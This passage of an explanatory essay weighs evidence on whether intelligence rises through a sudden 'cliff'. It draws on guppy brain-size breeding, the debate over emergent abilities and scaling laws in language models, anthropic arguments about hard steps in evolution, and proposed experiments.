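| Difference in brain size between the lines | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Males | 7.7% | 7.8% | 13.8% | no figure |
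| Females | 9.0% | 10.3% | no figure | 15.4% |

The response looks uneven, but differences of a few percentage points may just be measurement error. The fourth-generation figure comes from only 36 males, and *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* gives about 12.5% for the fifth generation.

If each line moved half the distance in the first two generations, female brains changed by about 2.2% per generation. At that rate, brain size would triple in about 50 generations, compared with something like 80,000 for hominins. So slow growth in the fossil record doesn't mean brains were hard to enlarge.

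The guppies could not have kept up this pace for long. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* links the fast response to standing genetic variation, the variants already present in the population. Breeders can bring such variants together within a few generations. Once the useful ones have spread to every fish, further growth requires new mutations.

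### Are the larger brains better?

The breeders selected for brain size, not intelligence, so they had to measure capability separately. Marhounová and colleagues counted the neurons of 53 females and found 11.9% more in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained ones, at about the same density, so selection had added neurons as well as volume.

In the original test of learning, the researchers placed a card with two symbols on one side of a fish's tank and a card with four on the other. They fed each fish beside only one of the two numbers, then removed the food and watched which side the fish swam to first. After two generations of selection, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones. They also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

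Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that this was evidence of better cognition. They suggested that small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so had no chance to learn, or that large-brained fish might simply prefer four symbols. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the fish got no food outside the training and testing sessions, so they must all have eaten. They had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant preference linked to brain size.

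The reply about food is convincing. The reply about preferences is weaker, because a test that finds no significant preference can still miss a modest one. Later experiments are stronger evidence than either reply because they used other tasks and rewards. Large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was a female. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better among predators, but large-brained males did not.

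The results are not always easy to interpret. Van der Bijl and colleagues showed 336 guppies a fishing lure painted to look like a predator. Large-brained females made fewer and shorter approaches to inspect it than small-brained females did, but males showed no such difference. Perhaps the large-brained females needed less information to recognise the danger, as the researchers suggest, but they could also have been more timid.

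Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) used a harder test in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. They trained 96 female guppies to find food under either a red or a yellow disc, then switched the colours ten times. An animal that learns that the colours sometimes swap should adapt faster with each switch. The large-brained fish learned faster within each round, but both groups made more errors as the switches went on. Boussard and colleagues conclude that a difference in brain size of this kind affects learning and memory but is too small to produce the differences in strategy seen between species. This is mild evidence against a cliff close to the guppies' starting point, since more neurons improved an existing skill without creating a new one.

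In *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019), large-brained guppies in safe conditions lived 22% shorter lives than small-brained ones. Two generations of breeding were enough to improve learning, so the necessary variants were readily available to natural selection, which had presumably not favoured them because of the disadvantages of large brains. Easy gains in capability can therefore remain unused for a long time, as Christiano supposed for chimpanzees.

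The costs may depend on which part of the brain grows. In other guppy lines, researchers selected for the size of the telencephalon, a region important for learning and decisions. Studies of these lines have not reported smaller guts or fewer offspring. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports that groups of fish with larger telencephalons decided faster when they faced a model predator. But *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* found no effect on how groups move through open water.

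### From guppies to hominins

The guppy experiment covers only a small part of a change as large as the human one, because tripling the size of a brain would take seven or eight successive increases of 15.4%. It also can't rule out a small cliff within its own range, because comparing a large-brained line with a small-brained one shows only the total gain. To check for one, researchers would have to give the same test to fish from each generation and see whether every increase in brain size brought some of the gain.

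In *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, a National Geographic article, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello said she was concerned about extending the result to other species and wanted to see similar experiments in mammals. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish*, a review of self-control in fish, concludes that current knowledge doesn't support a general link between brain size and cognitive ability. In one self-control task, guppies did about as well as most of the mammals and birds tested.

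Guppies also don't build up knowledge over generations as people do. If slightly better copying started cumulative culture in our ancestors, we can't measure the size of that effect in fish with slightly better memories. The experiment is good evidence that selection can enlarge a brain quickly and that some learning improves with it, but it provides little evidence about how steeply capability rises near the human level.

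### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

Experiments on neural networks are easier to control than experiments on fish, because a researcher can choose a network's size, training data and training method exactly, then change one of them and train again.

Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Their *loss* measures how badly they predict it. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues, and in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, reported that loss falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters or computing power. The usual form of such a *scaling law* is:

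loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0.05, each doubling of computing power cuts the loss by 3.4%, and ten doublings cut it by 29%. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from small models, so developers could predict the loss of a large model before they trained it.

We can't read a model's abilities directly from its loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain scale, and then did much better. According to *Emergence* (2025), the 2022 paper's appendix lists 137 such abilities. If these leaps were real, there could be many cliffs in ability even where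 loss improves smoothly.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Take the earlier test on which only a perfect ten-word answer scores, with tokens in place of words. The chance of a perfect answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
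|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tokens right | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Whole answers right | 0.1% | 1.3% | 11% | 60% |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount from each column to the next, but almost all of the rise in the bottom row comes at the end. Even within the last step, the rise is gradual. Halfway through it, at an accuracy of 0.875 per token, the model gets 26% of answers right, so the first half of the step adds about 15 percentage points and the second about 34.

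Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test with 100 questions, the model with an accuracy of 0.50 has a 91% chance of getting every question wrong. A researcher who saw that score might conclude that the ability was absent, although a test with 100,000 questions would show about a hundred correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many apparent leaps disappeared when they used smoother measures or better statistics.

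### Leaps that remain on smoother measures

A smooth measure can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the use of the Brier score on multiple-choice questions. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and that option's true value, which is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't, so a lower score is better.

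On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on the first option gets a Brier score of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, averaging 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Its error is half as large, though neither model picks the right answer more often than chance. If small models learn to spread probability across the options and only large ones learn the answers, the Brier score can improve steadily while the ability appears late.

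The same paper compares models by loss instead of size, and finds that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the earlier paper's conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also rejects the view that all the leaps are illusions. It names modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols among the tasks where discontinuities remain after a change of metric. It questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which results counted as emergent. They required the total range of scores to be more than 100 times the median difference between one model and the next. A series that gained 1 point, then 1, then 50, then 1 would not count, because its range of 53 is only 53 times the median difference.

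Researchers still disagree about how many of the original cases were real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims a leap, such as using a continuous score, removing worked examples from the prompt and looking for changes inside the network that precede the visible one. Removing worked examples matters because some large models may do well mainly by picking up the task from the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reviews work by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that this skill, together with memory and knowledge of language, explained the supposedly emergent abilities they studied.

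Sudden changes can also occur while a single network trains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several measures of the text that small models produced, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they changed abruptly at the same time. Because these measures were continuous, an all-or-nothing score can't explain the change. But a sudden change during training isn't good evidence of a cliff, since Saxe's simple networks learned in sudden stages on a landscape without cliffs.

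### The same network, trained hundreds of times

Most scaling experiments train only one network of each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, and those of the same size differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training data.

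In one experiment, small Transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Across 200 random seeds for each network size, the networks often split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As networks got larger, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually.

An invented example shows how this can produce a leap. Suppose a network that learns the skill scores 90%, one that doesn't scores 0%, and the chance of learning it rises steadily with size:

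| Size of network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning the skill | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Average score over many seeds | 18% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The average score rises in a straight line with network size, but the most common score jumps. If many laboratories each trained one network of every size, about 54% of them would see scores jump once from 0% to 90% and never fall back. The jump would come at different sizes in different laboratories, and each might mistake the size it found for a fixed threshold.

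Human evolution is a single run, like one of these laboratory runs. Even if our ancestors gained some ability suddenly, in a second run from the same starting point they might have gained it much earlier, much later or never. So the date of a jump in one lineage is poor evidence of how large a brain has to be for the ability to appear.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether their two groups came from using an all-or-nothing score. They replaced that score with the loss on whichever token in an answer the network predicted worst. This loss changes continuously as the predictions improve, but the two groups remained. So some abilities do tend to be either present or absent in a trained network.

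They found a similar pattern in larger models. Training a large language model hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5, an existing family of models, replaced some of the final weights with random ones and continued the training. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions:

| Share of multiple-choice questions in the training data | Result for the model with 0.5 billion parameters |
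|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs score close to 0% |
| 10% | Some runs score close to 0%, others 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All runs score around 25% or more |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the low group had not learned to answer in the right format, which makes much of this leap less impressive than it sounds. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the higher level in every run with the 10% mixture. The groups also appeared in the loss on the questions, but the models' ordinary training loss varied smoothly from seed to seed, so a scaling law for the overall loss would not have predicted the split.

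A third experiment shows why networks might divide into groups. Small Transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. They were then tested on new sentences to see which rule they had learned. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks followed a rule more consistently, but some had learned the wrong one.

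Finding two groups of networks does not establish a cliff, because networks with different seeds start from entirely different weights. A successful network and a failed one may be far apart on the landscape, with a smooth slope between them. The adding task offers a better candidate for a cliff. Success on longer numbers appeared abruptly when the networks reached three layers, or two of the parallel units called attention heads in each layer. Layers, like mutations, come only in whole units. But a layer contains many thousands of weights, so adding one is still a large design change.

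The size at which an ability appears also depends on the training. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues in which extra training on a specific task made some abilities appear in smaller models. Each of these experiments therefore describes the landscape only near the designs that researchers tested, and only under one training method. Extrapolating beyond those designs can fail badly. In the adding task, single-layer networks were perfect on numbers of the same length as those in their training data, but they failed on longer ones however wide the researchers made them. Deeper networks could succeed, but the single-layer networks' scores gave no sign of this.

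## How strong is the historical evidence, and what data would settle the question?

How far the fast human rise should move someone towards believing in a cliff depends mainly on what they think natural selection was doing at the time. For illustration, suppose a rise this fast had an 80% chance of happening if there was a cliff. On a smooth landscape, suppose it had an 80% chance if selection turned to the relevant abilities late, but only a 10% chance if selection was steady. Someone who gave a cliff a 30% probability before looking at the human record should then change their mind as follows:

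| Probability of late selection | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the rise on a smooth landscape | 17% | 45% | 73% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of a cliff | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Probability of a cliff afterwards | 67% | 43% | 32% |

People in all three columns can agree about every fossil and stone tool. Their answers range from 32% to 67% only because they disagree about the optimisation process.

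The 10% figure is generous to the cliff hypothesis, because a long steep slope could also produce a fast rise under steady selection. Raising it to 40% reduces the ratio in the first column from 4.7 to 1.8. Culture also weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that selection came late and, independently, a 50% chance that a threshold in copying made the rise as likely as a cliff would. There is then a 75% chance that at least one applies, the ratio is about 1.3, and the probability of the cliff hypothesis rises only from 30% to 35%.

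Reconstructing the history of selection would change the probability of a cliff far more than any improvement in the dating of skulls could. Someone who started at even odds on late selection and still believes the landscape is smooth should now be 89% confident that selection came late. The probability of a cliff in the middle column would increase from 43% to 77% if geneticists found that selection had been steady, and fall back to 30% if they found that it had come late. (This assumes that late selection was equally likely with and without a cliff, and that a cliff would have produced the rise in either case.)

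### Only successful lineages can ask

These figures aren't corrected for selection bias. People will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. People would observe that intelligence evolved on their planet in either case, so on the most straightforward view that observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favors neither possibility.

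Their two possibilities combine smoothness with ease for evolution, but either can occur without the other. Evolution will easily climb a cliff if one common mutation is enough, while a smooth slope may be practically out of reach if it starts on the far side of a deep valley.

How much the bias matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading answers with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

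- The *self-sampling assumption* tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group of people who actually exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.
- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads, your room number cancels this, and you end up at even odds.

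Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans exist does not change the 30% prior for a cliff, because every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, it can. For example, human-level intelligence might appear on one inhabited planet in ten if the landscape is smooth, but on one in a thousand if there is a cliff that evolution rarely reaches. A smooth landscape would then produce 100 times as many observers like us, so the 30% would fall to about 0.4% before considering any fossil evidence.

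Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so little evidence. The self-indication assumption has other extreme consequences. Anyone who uses it and gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that there are. The assumption also counts only against rare events, so it doesn't make a cliff less likely if evolution finds it as easily as a slope.

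### Did luck make the rise look fast?

The bias could also distort the apparent speed of evolution, as it did with the lucky lockpickers. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) traces this argument to the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983 Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. He argued that if intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth, and that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution took about as long as a star lasts. He concluded that intelligence usually needs far more time than a planet has, and that we are one of the rare cases where it came early.

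He attributed this to one or two *hard steps*. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as essential steps that were "against the odds within the allowed time". If there are *n* of them and each has to wait for the one before, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that stay habitable for a time *T* and produce intelligence before it runs out:

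share that succeed by time *t* = (*t* ÷ *T*)ⁿ

Later estimates leave Earth only about another billion years, which allows for more hard steps than Carter thought. If 4.5 billion years have passed, 1.1 billion remain and there were seven hard steps, about 22% of the planets that completed them all would have done so as early as Earth. With 20 hard steps, only about 1% would have. The date of our arrival is therefore evidence against a long series of hard steps.

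On the successful planets, hard steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history, whatever their difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. To see roughly why, suppose the last of seven hard steps produced humans, and the other six happened at random times over the previous 4 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the last 6 million years is about 0.9%.

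Yudkowsky doubts that the human line took even one hard step after *Australopithecus*. Whether he is right depends on when the wait for such a step began. If *Australopithecus* was the first animal that could have taken it, a wait of 5 million years is suspiciously short, because hard steps typically take hundreds of millions of years even on planets lucky enough to complete them. If any mammal with a fairly good brain could have taken it, the wait may have lasted 50 million years. Yudkowsky considers even that improbable for a hard step, though not quite impossible.

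Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the speed of the human rise. This is good evidence against a cliff that evolution would normally have taken billions of years to find, but it is no evidence against one that evolution could climb with an ordinary mutation.

A hard step for evolution may also be easy for an engineer. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times because useful intermediate forms are scarce. An engineer, by contrast, can imagine the finished wheel and build it.

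Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. People who propose them usually choose events that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. But an event can seem unique for other reasons. Other lineages may have gone through the same change and died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first species to change may have taken the space and resources that a second would have needed.

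They use an amoeba called *Paulinella* to illustrate how a lineage could be lost. Plants and most algae inherited photosynthesis from a single ancient event, in which a cell took in a bacterium and kept it. *Paulinella* acquired a different bacterium in much the same way only about 100 million years ago, and biologists know of just three photosynthetic species in the group. If these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would now suspect that such an event had happened twice. Similarly, human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among hominins before all but our own species died out.

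Carter had also said it was hard to think of anything that would have delayed our arrival. Mills and colleagues answer that people couldn't live permanently on an Earth with less than about half of today's oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, or the last 9% of the planet's history, so humans could not have appeared on a young Earth even if every step was easy. The researchers claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

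Their explanation resembles Christiano's, because in both a change in conditions ends a long delay without changing the landscape. But oxygen can't explain the timing of the human rise, because there had been enough of it for hundreds of millions of years before the first hominin.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own lineage, but not that it evolved in any other. This makes *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities, unusually valuable evidence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which didn't have to evolve for humans to exist. If we initially consider it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

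The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Our line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all learn, remember and use tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

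So it probably doesn't take extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a crow's. But the common ancestor may have had some rare feature, perhaps in the earliest neurons, that made all later intelligence possible. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes, which evolved many times but always use opsins, a family of proteins already present in the common ancestor.

Clever birds and octopuses provide much less evidence about whether the path from ape to human intelligence is smooth, because none of them reached human level. Their brains may also work in ways that are hard to improve much further. A chess program can beat any person, but programmers can't easily turn it into a general reasoner, and a crow's brain might have similar limits. The absence of other species with human-level intelligence doesn't show that this level is hard to reach from an ape's, since humans have driven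 many species to extinction and might have prevented any rival from evolving.

Mills and colleagues are more confident that the differences are gradual. They quote a comparison of animal intelligence that found no higher human ability that lacks a precursor in other species. This is evidence against a cliff between having none of an ability and having a little, but there could still be one between having a little and having a lot, as there may be with language.

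Birds and octopuses would be more useful evidence if researchers gave the same tests to many related species, such as the hundred-plus species in the crow family. If scores rose gradually with the number of neurons across species, there would probably be no cliff in that range. If the species fell into two distinct groups, and octopuses and their relatives did the same when tested on the same abilities, that would be good evidence for a cliff. Bird and octopus brains are so different in design that a quirk of one lineage could hardly explain both results.

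### Which measurements would separate the hypotheses?

AI Impacts lists three questions whose answers could make the argument from human evolution compelling: whether individual humans are far better than apes at things evolution was selecting for, how much of human success comes from individual ability rather than shared innovations, and how brain size relates quantitatively to intelligence and to particular skills.

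Several other questions remain open. If natural selection began to favour intelligence, when did that happen, and what evidence is there besides the rise in human capability? What corresponds to selection pressure in AI, given that developers' idea of a useful system also changes? Which measure of growth should forecasters extrapolate, given that a skill, a company's revenue and the whole economy can follow different curves?

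Five kinds of measurement would bear most directly on the landscape:

| Measurement | Expected with a cliff | Expected on a smooth landscape | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of selection on cognitive traits over time | Capability speeds up although selection does not | Capability speeds up as selection does, unless the slope steepens | Good for recent millennia, rough before that |
| Number and size of the genetic changes | One or a few changes bring most of the gain | A great many changes each bring a little | Possible in cells and animals, mostly not in people |
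| Breeding animals for social learning | A sudden gain while selection stays the same | A steady gain, if heritable variation lasts | Decades of work with a fast-breeding species |
| AI training runs that vary one design feature | Most of the gain comes between two settings, however close | Closer settings bring smaller gains | Possible now with small models |
| Capability tests chosen in advance | A jump between the same two designs on every scale | Size and place of the jump depend on the scale | Possible now |

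Measuring selection would do the most to correct the calculation at the start of this section. Ancient DNA covers only the last 18,000 years well, but present-day genomes contain traces of older selection. Shulman and Bostrom mention work that compares how quickly useful genetic changes spread in different primate lineages. If geneticists found ten times as many such changes in brain-related genes in the human line as in the chimpanzee line, stronger selection would be a very plausible cause of the human rise. If the counts were equal, it would be hard to attribute the rise to late selection.

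These counts would cover the whole period since the split, so they couldn't show whether selection grew stronger before or after capability rose. Many genes active in the brain also do other jobs, and selection may have favoured them for those. If capability grew faster under steady selection, that would only show that the landscape had become steeper, as in Model B.

Yudkowsky argues that someone who expects geneticists to find enormous selection for intelligence in the human line should also find it plausible that humans are vastly smarter than chimpanzees. Mutations rarely spread unless they bring a real advantage, so that much selection should have produced a large gain in ability.

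### Counting the genetic changes

The most direct evidence for a cliff in human evolution would come from individual mutations. Suppose a thousand mutations together made our ancestors a thousand times more capable. If they contributed equally, each added about 0.7%, and reversing one would have an effect too small to notice. If one mutation was responsible for almost all of the gain, reversing it would remove about 99.9% of the ability.

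An experiment that reverses mutations could show a cliff where there was none. Yudkowsky describes chains of dependent mutations, in which a mutation B spreads because it helps in the presence of A, and later versions of A then come to rely on B. After enough rounds, removing any one part can stop the whole system from working, even though each part brought only a small gain when it arrived.

For the same reason, studying people with a damaged copy of a gene can't show how much that gene contributed when it first spread. If damage to a gene disables speech, that gene may still have been one of hundreds that speech required.

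A better experiment would add the human changes to an ape's genome one at a time, roughly in the order they evolved, and test the resulting animals. Nobody could do this for all the relevant mutations, and it would raise serious ethical problems long before it produced an animal that could talk. Researchers can add human genes to mice, or to brain tissue grown in a dish, and count the resulting neurons, but they can't tell from tissue in a dish whether the extra neurons would have helped anyone learn a language.

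### Breeding for social learning

Guppy breeders selected for brain size and tested capability afterwards. To test the account based on culture, breeders would have to select for social learning itself, for example by mating the animals that learn most from watching another animal open a box. This would be a modest version of Ngo's imaginary experiment with monkeys. Monkeys take about five years per generation, so 100 generations would take about 500 years. Mice can produce four generations a year, so the same number would take 25 years.

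The breeders would keep several lines under equal selection, along with an unselected line for comparison. They would measure heritability in every generation, because a loss of genetic variation slows progress on any landscape. Mouse embryos survive freezing, so they could revive an early generation and test it alongside the newest one, which would rule out changes in equipment or handling as the cause of any difference.

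If the landscape is smooth, the gain should stay roughly proportional to the strength of selection and to heritability. One line might suddenly improve several times as fast if a cliff is within reach. The researchers could then look for the mutation responsible and check whether other lines that acquire it improve in the same way. They should measure how quickly each animal learns instead of recording only success or failure, since a pass mark can make gradual improvement look like a leap.

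Researchers could use the same animals to look for a threshold in culture. At intervals, they could teach one mouse a skill, let a second learn from the first, a third from the second, and so on. They would count how many animals passed the skill along. If the chains became much longer while individual learning improved slowly, that would be a threshold effect on a smooth landscape.

Even a clear result would have limits. Breeding might make the mice tamer, hungrier or more interested in other mice without making them better at learning from other mice. A small population also has few new mutations, so a cliff that requires a rare one could fail to appear for thousands of generations. Mice also start far from the abilities that separate humans from chimpanzees.

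Simulated evolution would avoid some of these problems, because researchers could repeat it many times. But simulating the whole history of brains is far from feasible. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating all the neurons from a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest computer when they wrote performed about 10¹⁶. They think a well-designed search could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but can't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders. Smaller simulations are feasible and could show how often steady selection for general problem-solving produces jumps, though the results would depend on how the programmers had set up the simulated brains and their world.

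### Changing one feature of an AI system

AI offers the most practical test, because researchers can set the design exactly and divide a change into smaller ones. For example, a Transformer can compare all parts of a text at once. Researchers could give this ability to 0, 8, 16, 24 or all 32 layers of a network. If most of the gain came between 8 and 16, they would try 12, and continue until they were comparing networks that differed in a single layer. They could then set the comparisons in that layer to a quarter, half or three-quarters of full strength.

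At a cliff, the gain between two settings would remain however close together the settings were. Every network would need the same training data and total computation, so a design that used more computation per training step would get fewer steps.

Each setting would also need many random seeds, because some networks of the same design can succeed while others fail. If half the runs at some setting succeed, an estimate of the success rate has a typical error of about 7 percentage points with 50 runs and about 3.5 with 200. With too few runs, chance differences between settings could easily look like a small cliff.

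Tuning is a harder problem. Engineers choose settings, such as the size of each training step, to suit a particular design, so a new design may fail only because it uses settings chosen for an old one. Researchers would have to tune every version with equal effort. Tests on small models can also mislead, since the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Finding one smooth path between two designs doesn't rule out a cliff on another path.

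AI Impacts discusses the related idea that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm whose discovery would bring an enormous advance. It finds the argument weak, but would take it seriously given strong reason to think that intelligence is an unusually simple invention and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities. Training runs of this kind could help with the first condition by showing how much a single idea improves performance at equal computing power. They would have to distinguish the simplicity of an idea from the size of the change it makes, because three new lines of code can alter how every weight in a network behaves, which is a large move across the landscape.

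### Choosing the tests in advance

All of these measurements need a scale for capability, and people who choose the scale after seeing the results can make a jump appear or disappear. Researchers should therefore publish their tests and scoring rules before running the experiment. They should report each result in several ways, such as the share of tasks completed, partial credit, and how long the tasks take a person.

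This is easy to do for AI, but it won't catch everything, because developers may train on material that resembles the tests, scores may reach the maximum, and a new ability may be one that nobody thought to test. It is harder for apes and humans, because nobody can ethically raise a child without culture to see what a human brain can do alone. Researchers can at least match the apes' upbringing more closely to that of the children they are compared with.

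Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side of the debate turn its view into growth curves and state in advance which historical observations would rule out which curves. Someone could then combine both sides' curves in one model, give simpler ones more weight, and update on the evidence. Yudkowsky expected this to produce a few yes-or-no answers rather than precise forecasts, and he thought much of the benefit would come from making people write down assumptions they had left vague.

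Even simple forecasts would let evidence accumulate. Suppose a believer in smooth landscapes gives each major AI model a 5% chance of performing far above the trend for the effort behind it, and a believer in cliffs gives it 20%. One such leap would multiply the odds in favour of cliffs by 4. Ten models without one would multiply them by about 0.18, if the chances are independent. But a believer in cliffs who expects a single leap at some unknown date might give each model only a 2% chance, against 0.5% on the smooth view. Ten models without a leap would then multiply the odds by only 0.86, so the two sides could watch AI for years and still have little reason to agree.
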